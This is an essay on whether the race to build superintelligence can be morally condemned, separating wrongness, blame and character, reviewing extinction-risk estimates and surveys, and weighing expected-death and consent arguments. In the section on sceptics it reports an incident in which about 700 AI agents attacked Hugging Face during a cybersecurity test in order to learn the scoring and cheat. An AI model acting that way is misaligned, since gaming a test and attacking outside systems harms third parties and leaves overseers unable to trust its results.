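# Whether the race to build advanced AI can be morally condemned, and how to argue about it without personal attacks

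## The dispute and the different things a moral charge can mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell products built on these models, such as chatbots and coding tools, and several say they are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it could bring a world without poverty or disease, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has compared the coming technology to a genie that can grant any wish. Both also say it might kill everyone. In 2023, as NDTV recounts, they and the chief executive of Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war.

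People have argued for years about whether it is wrong to keep building under those conditions. The argument reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied in public that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans.

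### The race, and the work inside a lab

The race is a competition in which each lab speeds up partly because it expects the others to keep going. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that when a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, its investors and the best researchers. So nobody wants to slow down first, even if everybody agrees that slowing down would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI wrote a version of this reasoning into its own rules, saying that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

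Distrust between the companies is another major reason the race continues. Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox* describes the industry as a chain of companies whose founders each wanted to stop an earlier one from winning: OpenAI against DeepMind, Anthropic against OpenAI, xAI against Anthropic. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds more ordinary pressures: OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within a year, they fear antitrust trouble if they agree with each other to pause, and Chinese start-ups have competitive models. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. In December, 80,000 Hours was still asking why the slowdown had not happened.

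People in AI labs distinguish capabilities work, which makes models more able, from safety work, which aims to keep models under control or to align them, meaning to make them act as intended. Coxon's field, research on how to train models, appears to be capabilities work. Hubinger does safety work. Many people who would condemn capabilities work would praise safety work, so their moral judgment of a job depends largely on which kind it is, and the distinction is blurry. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, that research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them, and that managers can tell a safety researcher to do something else or leave.

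A manager could still draw a usable line between paused and permitted work. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) sketches a pause in which a lab stops its largest training runs, and perhaps its small capabilities experiments too, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. Each company would define the pause by its existing teams, which is imprecise, but most employees would know whether their work was paused.

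### Why two forums matter so much

The dispute is sharpest on two online forums. LessWrong hosts long essays about reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of the labs' employees and harshest critics, and some of their early funders, come from these circles and know one another. Well before the labs had products to sell, LessWrong helped spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, posted its review of lab jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling such work an important option to consider and warning that some roles could do substantial harm. So a post that calls lab work wrong will be read by people who do that work, live with someone who does, or once recommended it to a friend. *What just happened?*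 describes a community that until recently hardly criticised the companies.

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander, an essayist whom both communities read closely, gave the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to a view he opposes. His definition, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, has three parts: companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if the race would continue without them; their employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety; and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. Mowshowitz and Irving both published objections in the first days of November, and Vitalik (2026) followed at the end of the month with *Contra Scott on SURA*. Vitalik also writes that an outsider who learns that the builders sincerely believe in the danger, and are building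 at full speed, will naturally wonder whether the builders belong to a death cult.

### Five claims

"They are doing something terrible" can mean several things, and people who start with one of them often finish with another. Five claims need separating:

1. The race is wrong as a collective practice.
2. This company acts wrongly.
3. This employee is blameworthy.
4. This employee is a bad person.
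5. This employee's argument can be dismissed.

The first two concern the wrongness of an act, meaning that it should not be done. The third concerns blameworthiness, meaning that a person may fairly be held at fault for the act. The fourth is a judgment of a person's whole character, and the fifth is about reasoning. Any of them can be true while the next one down is false.

Suppose three ferry companies cross a foggy strait where villagers, who don't use the ferries, fish from rowing boats. Passengers choose the quickest crossing, so all three companies sail faster in fog than they should, and a ferry will eventually hit somebody. Almost anyone would call the practice wrong. But one company is the slowest of the three, keeps the only rescue boat on the strait, and uses its seat on the harbour board to press for a speed limit binding on everyone. If it withdrew, its passengers would move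 to the faster boats. This company arguably does no wrong itself, even though it takes part in a wrongful practice.

The second company hides its near-miss reports from its crew, which is plainly wrong. The engineer it hired last month tunes the engines as asked, but she deserves no blame because she has seen only the doctored log. Her captain is at fault, because he has seen the real reports and sails at full speed anyway, being behind on his rent. But he also keeps his word and looks after his crew, and one failure of nerve is weak grounds for calling him a bad person.

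The third company employs a pilot who really is a bad person. He lies, bullies the deckhands and jokes about the rowing boats. He says that if his company alone slowed down, the passengers would go to the other two and the strait would be no safer. We can test that claim by looking at ticket sales, but not by judging his character.

Whether any frontier lab resembles the first ferry company is a disputed question of fact. Anthropic claims something similar for itself. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson quotes its argument that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe, and she finds the reasoning circular. Amodei has also written that the risks depend heavily on the choices of whoever builds AI, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and largely disputes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.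 If Amodei is right, somebody could condemn the race without blaming a particular company in it. If those choices make little difference, the first two claims will tend to be either both true or both false.

Some of the people in this dispute already separate these claims. Mowshowitz titles one section of his reply to Alexander "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil" and another "Ethical People Can Disagree With You". "Deontologically evil" here means evil by the nature of the act, whatever good might come of it. Vitalik calls Alexander's preferred plan the exact opposite of the ideals Alexander taught him, and in the same essay counts Alexander among his top five heroes.

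A person's conduct can be judged separately from what he says. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, gave an example in the discussion under his *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He imagined a lab worker who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, and that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next man. Soares called the action perhaps a bit cowardly and the statement courageous, provided the speaker means it. Ben and Lawrence went further in *Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?*, where they drew their sides at random and spent under two hours looking for the strongest arguments they could find. Readers can weigh those arguments, but they can't infer anything about either man's character from the side he argued.

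### Wrong on the facts, wrong on the evidence

The word "wrong" is also ambiguous. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason 2013) opens with a driver approaching a familiar junction in the middle of the night. If she speeds through without stopping, she can send an email in time to save many people a lot of money, but there is a small chance of another car, and a crash would probably kill someone. If she speeds through and, unknown to her, no car is coming, has she done wrong?

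On the fact-based view, which Mason calls objectivism, the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences, so speeding through was right. On the evidence-based view, which Mason calls prospectivism, the right act is the one it would be rational to choose given what the agent unavoidably doesn't know, so the driver may have done wrong even though nobody was hurt.

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), though Smith, in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, also credits Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but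 Jill has no way to tell which is which.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a complete cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, and that B and C are equally likely to be the fatal drug. Drug A then has an expected value of about 8, while B and C each have an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495. If B is in fact the cure, then on the fact-based view Jill ought to prescribe B. Jackson says that she ought to prescribe A, even though she knows for certain when she prescribes it that one of the other two drugs would do better.

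Most people side with Jackson on this case, but that doesn't settle the question. Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and held that the right act is still the one that would actually be best. Mason agrees that an example alone is no argument. Jackson's reason was that a theory of ethics must be able to guide a person's decisions, and people can't be guided by facts they don't know. Holly Smith used the same reason against the evidence-based view, giving the example of a doctor who knows the worst that each of three treatments could do but not how likely it is. A colleague tells him only that the treatment with the mildest worst outcome is not the best choice on the evidence, which leaves him about as stuck as Jill. Mason still defends the evidence-based view because he thinks morality requires people to account for their uncertainty when they rank their options.

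Nobody knows yet how the race will end, so anyone making a moral charge today has to judge the labs on the evidence available now. If superintelligence arrives and cures every disease, the labs may still have done what the driver did at the junction, and a catastrophe would not by itself prove that they had judged badly.

Wodak (2017), in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?*, describes Anna, who believes that only a red pill would cure her when in fact only a blue one would. In one sense she has a reason to take the red pill. Mason doesn't think that merely holding a belief like Anna's can make an act right, since people's actual beliefs can be crazy. Her standard is what a reasonable person in that position would believe, including reasonable estimates of probability and a reasonable grasp of what matters. By that standard, confidence doesn't excuse an engineer who has never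 looked at the arguments about extinction, and a critic's certainty of doom doesn't show that anyone has acted wrongly. Mason also allows that maximising expected value, as in the sum above, may be the wrong rule when a risk falls disproportionately on one person or group. It may then be better to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Jill has a safe drug available, and her choice determines what the patient takes. A lab's position is importantly different, because the other labs can continue if it stops. Alexander, as Mowshowitz summarises him, thinks a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. Much of the dispute over SURA is about whether a single company has any option like drug A.

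Whether someone is blameworthy is a further question, separate from whether she was right on the facts or on the evidence. If Jill prescribes B on a hunch and the patient recovers, she was right on the facts, wrong on the evidence, and blameworthy. If a skilfully forged journal article had persuaded her that B was safe, and B killed him, she would have been wrong on the facts, but nobody should blame her. Mason describes an officer, brainwashed by years in the army, who orders a court martial honestly believing that it is his duty. One can think his act irrational and still accept that he acted from conscience.

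### Which evidence bears on which claim

The evidence relevant to judging the race as a practice includes how likely catastrophe is, how large the benefits might be, whether the people exposed to the danger agreed to it, and whether the racers could stop together. Assessing that evidence doesn't require knowing anything about a particular engineer.

A moral charge against a company requires evidence of what it promised and what it did, and some estimate of what its rivals would do without it. For instance, 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. If the report is accurate, it counts against OpenAI, but it does not show which employees knew, objected or had any say.

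To blame an employee, we have to know what he knew or should have found out, what his work contributes, and what he would have lost by refusing. It is also hard to say how far he shares responsibility for what his employer does. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". That makes ignorance a poor excuse for that employee, and probably for others in the chat, though they may still have had a good reason to stay.

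Judging someone's character requires evidence of how they have acted over years and in different settings, which outsiders almost never have. A job title is weak evidence of character.

Facts about a speaker are relevant to dismissing an argument only where the argument depends on trusting the speaker. A safety researcher who says she has seen the internal tests and found them reassuring is asking people to take her word for it, so it is fair to question her honesty and bring up her shares in the company. If she says instead that a rival would have the same model within six months, people can look at the rival to assess that claim without having to trust her.

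## How likely the builders and other experts think catastrophe is

A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The moral case against the labs relies heavily on these estimates, partly because some of the high ones come from people who work at the labs. But two people who both say "10%" may be thinking of different outcomes and dates, and may assume different government responses.

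### What people in and around the labs have said

In September 2026, just after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He added that "the risk from present models is low", Financial Express reports. He is worried about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems start improving themselves. A critic who relies on his estimate therefore has more reason to object to the next training runs than to the chatbots already on sale.

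Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said the chance of extinction was at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives a similar figure from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites much higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

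| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | all humans killed | within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | extinction | no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | all humans killed | within a decade |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | extinction | no date |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | extinction | no date |
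| Marcus Williams (as reported) | 70% | extinction | three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Amodei's 25%, which he gave in 2025, is the chance that things go really badly, which could include outcomes that leave most people alive, not just extinction. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody intervenes, so it is compatible with a much lower overall estimate. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

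Summaries of forecasts can easily lose the dates. The one at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says Anthropic researchers fear extinction "this decade", which would mean by 2030, but the decade Hubinger meant runs to 2036.

These people also don't represent lab staff in general. Nanda spoke in an interview series run by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found interviewees through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers admit that safety teams are overrepresented and that those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say.

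The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which lab leaders signed in 2023, contains no estimate of the risk. It is good evidence that they publicly accepted the danger as real, but it doesn't show how large they thought the danger was, since someone who put the risk at half a percent could have signed it in good conscience.

### What the surveys found

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled people who publish at the leading AI conferences. For its main question, which sets no time limit, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second half covers futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens to them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that headlines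 about the 2023 edition reported a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", which leaves out disempowerment.

That edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but uses answers from December 2024. Its median was 10% and its mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

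One very high answer can pull the mean far above the median. If five researchers answered 0%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) would be 5%, but the mean would be 16.4%. The real answers were about as scattered. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the 2023 data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. It is misleading to say that AI researchers put the risk at 16%, because few of them hold that view.

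Opinion probably shifted only modestly between the two editions, even though the median doubled. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly over half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents did, depending on the wording. In the newest edition, with three wordings pooled, 51% did. The mean rose by only about two points, which also suggests a modest shift.

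Many of these worried researchers are also optimists. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. In the newest edition, AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most hopeful, and 34% chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. So a person can think the risk is high without thinking that the labs should slow down, let alone that they are doing wrong.

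The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a forecasting tournament in 2023. It had asked for forecasts from both specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was the specialists' estimate. The superforecasters' estimate was roughly ten times lower, at a few tenths of a percent.

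It isn't obvious which group to trust. People who fear AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers, which would raise the specialists' estimates. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and nothing has ever wiped out humanity, so their estimates may be too low if AI is unlike anything before it. Their success at forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead is also only weak evidence that they can forecast human extinction by 2100.

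### How far the numbers can be trusted

The most common complaint about the AI Impacts surveys is that most invitees don't respond. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected to the 2023 edition's 15% response rate, arguing that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have given lower estimates. The reader acknowledged that Grace's team had taken steps to counter this. The latest survey had a lower response rate, 10% of 19,874 invitations.

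Even if every researcher who did not answer would have said 0%, about 760 people with papers at leading AI venues, or roughly 4% of those invited, would still put the risk at 10% or more. The survey is a poor guide to opinion inside the labs, however, because frontier companies now publish less at those venues and their staff are probably underrepresented.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%. This version of the question also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", so wording may explain some of the gap. Wording affects even researchers' answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods covers four versions of the question, three with a median of 5% and one with a median of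 10%.

Estimates change even more when the outcome changes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm within five years if business went on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold that a few very bad cyberattacks could meet. The result is not an estimate of extinction, even though it sounds worse than anything in the table above.

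None of these figures is based on past cases, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 10% death rate, by contrast, is relying on thousands of earlier operations. Hinton told the BBC, while giving his own estimate, that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

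Repeating an estimate doesn't make it more reliable either. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the AI Impacts question, and their answers, with a median of 10%, agreed far more closely than the researchers' had. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models mostly echo what people have written. People who all read the same forums may echo each other in a similar way, although nobody has measured this.

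I would not base any argument on the difference between 10% and 15%. The numbers do support the weaker claim that many well-informed people, including some of the builders, do not regard the risk as negligible. This matters a great deal for blame, because an engineer at a frontier lab in 2026 can't plausibly say that nobody warned her.

### People who doubt the danger

The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe requires that companies succeed in building AI more capable than people, that the AI ends up with aims its makers didn't intend, and that nobody can stop it afterwards. A sceptic needs to refute only one of these claims. Some say that language models merely predict the next word and will never be truly intelligent. Others expect human-level AI to be many decades away, or think companies will build safe systems because dangerous ones are bad for business.

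Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, said of AI in 2023, "It's no different than how microwaves work." He was speaking to the New Yorker, as quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio offers an answer to this view in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Engineers design how a modern AI system learns, but they don't directly design how it behaves, and what it learns is extremely hard to inspect. To the objection that these systems only predict the next word, he replies that the danger depends on what a system can do and what it aims at, regardless of how it works inside.

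Bengio argues more generally that, with stakes this high, we need very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that most sceptics offer intuitions instead. This argument seems right against people who say the risk is zero, but it is weaker against those who think the risk is small, since we can't demand proof of safety for every disaster somebody can imagine.

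The events of July 2026 count against the microwave comparison. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted. SMARTmania reports that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. But an agent that cheats on a test is far less capable than one that can overpower humanity, and a sceptic can accept the investigators' whole account and still think it doesn't show that AI could do that.

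Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. A researcher can be more concerned about something else and still put the risk at 10%.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Another group of doubters thinks the warnings are a sales pitch. They argue that saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and that a company may delay regulation of present dangers by talking about distant ones. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and Axios notes that many people saw it as calculated fear marketing. Others saw it as a terrible public relations blunder.

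David Krueger, an AI researcher who now runs a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, told Canadian parliamentarians that the claim that warnings about AI are a publicity stunt is "demonstrably false". He says in the transcript on openparliament.ca that the concerns go back decades and that he was working in the field long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Survey evidence also shows that the concerns predate ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports AI Impacts' first poll, from 2016, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the outcome of machines outdoing people at every task would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

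The Obsolete Newsletter offers a second test. If fear of extinction sold AI, the heads of the biggest technology companies would be expected to spread it. About two years after ChatGPT's release, the newsletter reviewed their public statements and found that only Elon Musk had said outright that AI threatens human existence. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Huang had all dismissed the idea, though they had at least as much to sell.

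Neither test clears every executive. Even Krueger allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but in 2024 he published an essay about the future that didn't mention extinction. A commenter on the newsletter thought it looked as if Altman had used the fear to raise money and dropped it once it became inconvenient. The author largely accepted that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

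Lab employees' assurances that they are sincere are weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind made this point to Palisade's interviewers, inviting viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Still, the theory that the warnings are marketing can't explain why academics with nothing to sell gave similar numbers a decade ago. And an executive who does use the warnings as marketing isn't knowingly gambling with everybody's life, but he can still be condemned for trying to make money by frightening people with a danger he doesn't believe in.

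### Whose number counts

Suppose two engineers at a frontier lab do identical work on training runs. Priya has read the arguments and puts the risk of extinction at 20%. Tom has never looked into it and puts it at zero. If blame depends only on a person's own estimate, then Priya is doing something dreadful, Tom is innocent, and the easiest way to keep a clear conscience is to avoid reading about the subject.

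Mason judges wrongness by what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe, which avoids this result. A reasonable person in Tom's job would find out what the experts think, and would learn that informed estimates range from a few tenths of a percent to 50% and beyond. Tom's belief that the risk is zero doesn't excuse him, because he never examined it. A third engineer who has studied the arguments and settled on 1% may be mistaken, but it would be harsh to blame him for the belief itself.

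Priya's own estimate also matters because someone who knowingly takes part can't say that she didn't see the danger. She needs some other defence, such as a belief that her work makes the outcome safer. The same goes for a company whose leaders have put estimates on record.

A critic who is 90% sure of doom has strong reason to refuse a job at a lab, but by Mason's standard his certainty doesn't put Priya in the wrong unless her evidence supports it. He would often do better to start from her estimate of 20% and argue that this risk is already too high, because then he doesn't have to win the whole dispute about AI first.

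People outside the labs also have a claim, because they would bear the risk without having chosen it. If a firm stored explosives next to a school, the parents would ask to see a calculation of the danger and wouldn't accept the founder's hunch that it was tiny. Bengio's burden of proof is most convincing as a demand on whoever exposes other people to danger. No lab can meet that demand with an estimate of the risk because, as Hinton admits, nobody knows how to make one.

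### The charge at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, which is below even the superforecasters' figure, a lab can answer most critics by pointing to the diseases AI might cure. A critic can still object that even a small chance of killing eight billion people is a large expected loss, or that nobody asked those people whether they accept the risk. The critic can also question whether such a low estimate is justified. If there is a 2% chance that the sceptics' reasoning contains a mistake, and the true risk in that case is 10%, the possibility of a mistake alone contributes 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, twice the original estimate.

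If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, somewhat below the estimate from specialists in the 2023 tournament, the moral judgment depends heavily on what labs would have to give up to be more cautious. A lab that could halve the risk by spending another year on tests, but won't because a rival might launch first, is open to a serious charge of recklessness. If no such step exists, and the benefits are as large as the labs claim, reasonable people will disagree about whether to go ahead.

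At 10%, the comparison with ordinary industries is damning. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. IDM reports that many risk frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", even when the bar for catastrophe is much lower, at a million deaths. Some researchers who accept roughly this number would still go faster, so the argument from benefits keeps some force. But a lab that accepts it will usually fall back on arguing that the danger exists whether or not it takes part and that others would handle it worse. That defence depends on how far the lab's own work raises or lowers the 10%.

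If the risk of catastrophe is 50%, hardly any benefit to the living could justify the gamble, and builders have to rely entirely on the comparative defence. They would have to believe that taking part makes survival considerably more likely than refusing and pressing others to stop would. Irving, who puts the risk at roughly 50%, doesn't accept that the labs are trapped. "They could just stop unilaterally," he told Reuters. But only 26% of the researchers in AI Impacts' newest survey put the risk at 25% or more, so a critic who starts from 50% will spend most of his time arguing about that estimate.

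## The case that building it is a grave wrong

Several people who build AI think it has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone. Concluding from this that building superintelligence is gravely wrong requires a moral argument, and critics have used at least four. The simplest is based on the expected number of deaths. Others are based on consent, on what each person could reasonably object to, or on who may decide for everybody. These arguments rest on different premises, so a lab may have a good answer to one and none to another.

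### Counting expected deaths

The first argument works like the sum for Jill's three drugs, with the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive in place of her patient.

1. It is gravely wrong to do something with an enormous expected death toll, unless it brings benefits that outweigh the deaths and that no safer course could bring.
2. Building superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing everyone.
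3. Its expected death toll is therefore 0.10 × 8.2 billion = 820 million.
4. Either the benefits don't outweigh that toll, or a safer course, such as building it later, could bring them too.
5. So building superintelligence now is gravely wrong.

A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. This calculation should use only estimates of extinction. The 10% median in AI Impacts' newest survey also covers disempowerment, so using it would overstate the deaths.

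The 820 million expected deaths are also for the race as a whole, and a single company is responsible only for the difference it makes. If one lab's work raises the risk from 10% to 10.5%, it adds 41 million expected deaths, and if it lowers the risk to 9.5%, it prevents the same number.

On these premises either everyone dies or nobody does, so 820 million is an average and not a death toll anyone expects. That weakens the usual reason for trusting such sums. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variation averages out, and a compulsory rule really will save about 100 people a year. Now suppose someone must choose, just once, between a 0.001 chance of killing fifty people and a 0.1 chance of killing one. The first option has fewer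 expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but she can't know which will kill fewer people, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to choose by expected deaths. He adds that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large for chance to average out, however many decisions we group together. The same is plainly true of extinction.

Rejecting the expected-value calculation doesn't necessarily help the labs. Many people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty die, even though this doubles the expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes this extra caution about large disasters as common, and counts it as a point against the expected-value rule that the rule forbids such caution. Someone this cautious will think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than 820 million expected deaths in ordinary accidents.

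The expected loss of life is far larger if we count future generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8.2 billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years. That makes 12,500 generations, or about 100 trillion people, so a 10% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of about 10 trillion lives. Even a risk ten thousand times smaller, 0.001%, would mean losing about a billion in expectation.

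These totals depend on a guess about the million years and on the assumption that people who never exist have lost something. Decker rejects that assumption in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He counts non-existence as a zero and points out that even the smallest change in history alters who gets conceived, so no particular future people are waiting to be born. That seems right, so no future person could complain. But one can still think it would be a terrible loss if there were no more people at all.

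Concern for the long future can also support building superintelligence. Decker notes that if superintelligence helped people settle the galaxy, anyone who cares about the number of people would have a reason to want it. But this is no reason to hurry, because a delay of fifty years is trivial beside a million years. Concern for the long future is therefore a strong argument for building superintelligence later and more safely, but a much weaker one for never building it.

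Labs dispute premise 4 most, because they expect AI to prevent many deaths and think more people would die if it were delayed. Critics instead worry, as Mason does, that comparing total expected deaths ignores who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 0.9 chance of dying, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so the manager would have to send the repairman to minimise expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational manager may refuse because sending the repairman would be unfair to him. If we judge the labs by totals alone, a large enough benefit to some people would justify any risk to the rest.

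### Risk without consent

Surgeons ask for a patient's consent before they operate, even when the operation is clearly worth the risk. Ordinary morality gives people a say over dangers to their own lives, and critics of the labs can argue from that principle.

1. Nobody may expose another person to a serious risk of death without her consent, unless some recognised exception applies.
2. Labs that build superintelligence expose everyone to such a risk.
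3. Almost nobody has consented.
4. No exception applies.
5. So the labs wrong almost everyone, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

Decker thinks that people who reason like this can't oppose AI without hypocrisy. We might run somebody over when we drive to work, or give a friend the flu when we chat, and we don't ask permission first. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) takes up this objection, well known in philosophy, that a right against every risk would rule out all ordinary activities. In *The paralysis argument* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill argue more broadly that because everyday acts have huge, unforeseeable long-run effects, strict rules against doing harm would seem to imply, absurdly, that we should do as little as possible.

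The objection is right that risk alone can't be the wrong. The obvious repair is to say that a person's rights protect her only against risks above a certain size, but Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) explains why such a threshold is hard to defend. Under traditional theories of rights, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since these theories have no minimum for certain harms, it is hard to see what principle could justify a minimum for merely possible ones. Nozick did not conclude that people may impose any risk they like. He suggested in a footnote that something other than probability might tell us where to draw the line, and added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this sort.

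Hansson has since offered a candidate, which he calls preliminary. He presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. He considers five conditions under which it might be acceptable to expose someone to a risk, and each is meant to mend a fault in the one before:

1. The benefits to anybody outweigh the risk. This would let a factory poison its neighbours a little as long as the rest of the country gained enough.
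2. The benefits to the exposed person herself outweigh the risk. This would ban driving, because a stranger's car journey does nothing for her.
3. She benefits directly, or else she belongs to a system in which several people bear the same risk and the system is worth it to her. Driving passes, but two factories whose neighbours each use the other factory's product would fail.
4. The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The factories pass, but so does a society where one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be living alone.
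5. The system is also equitable, so that she gets a fair share of its advantages.

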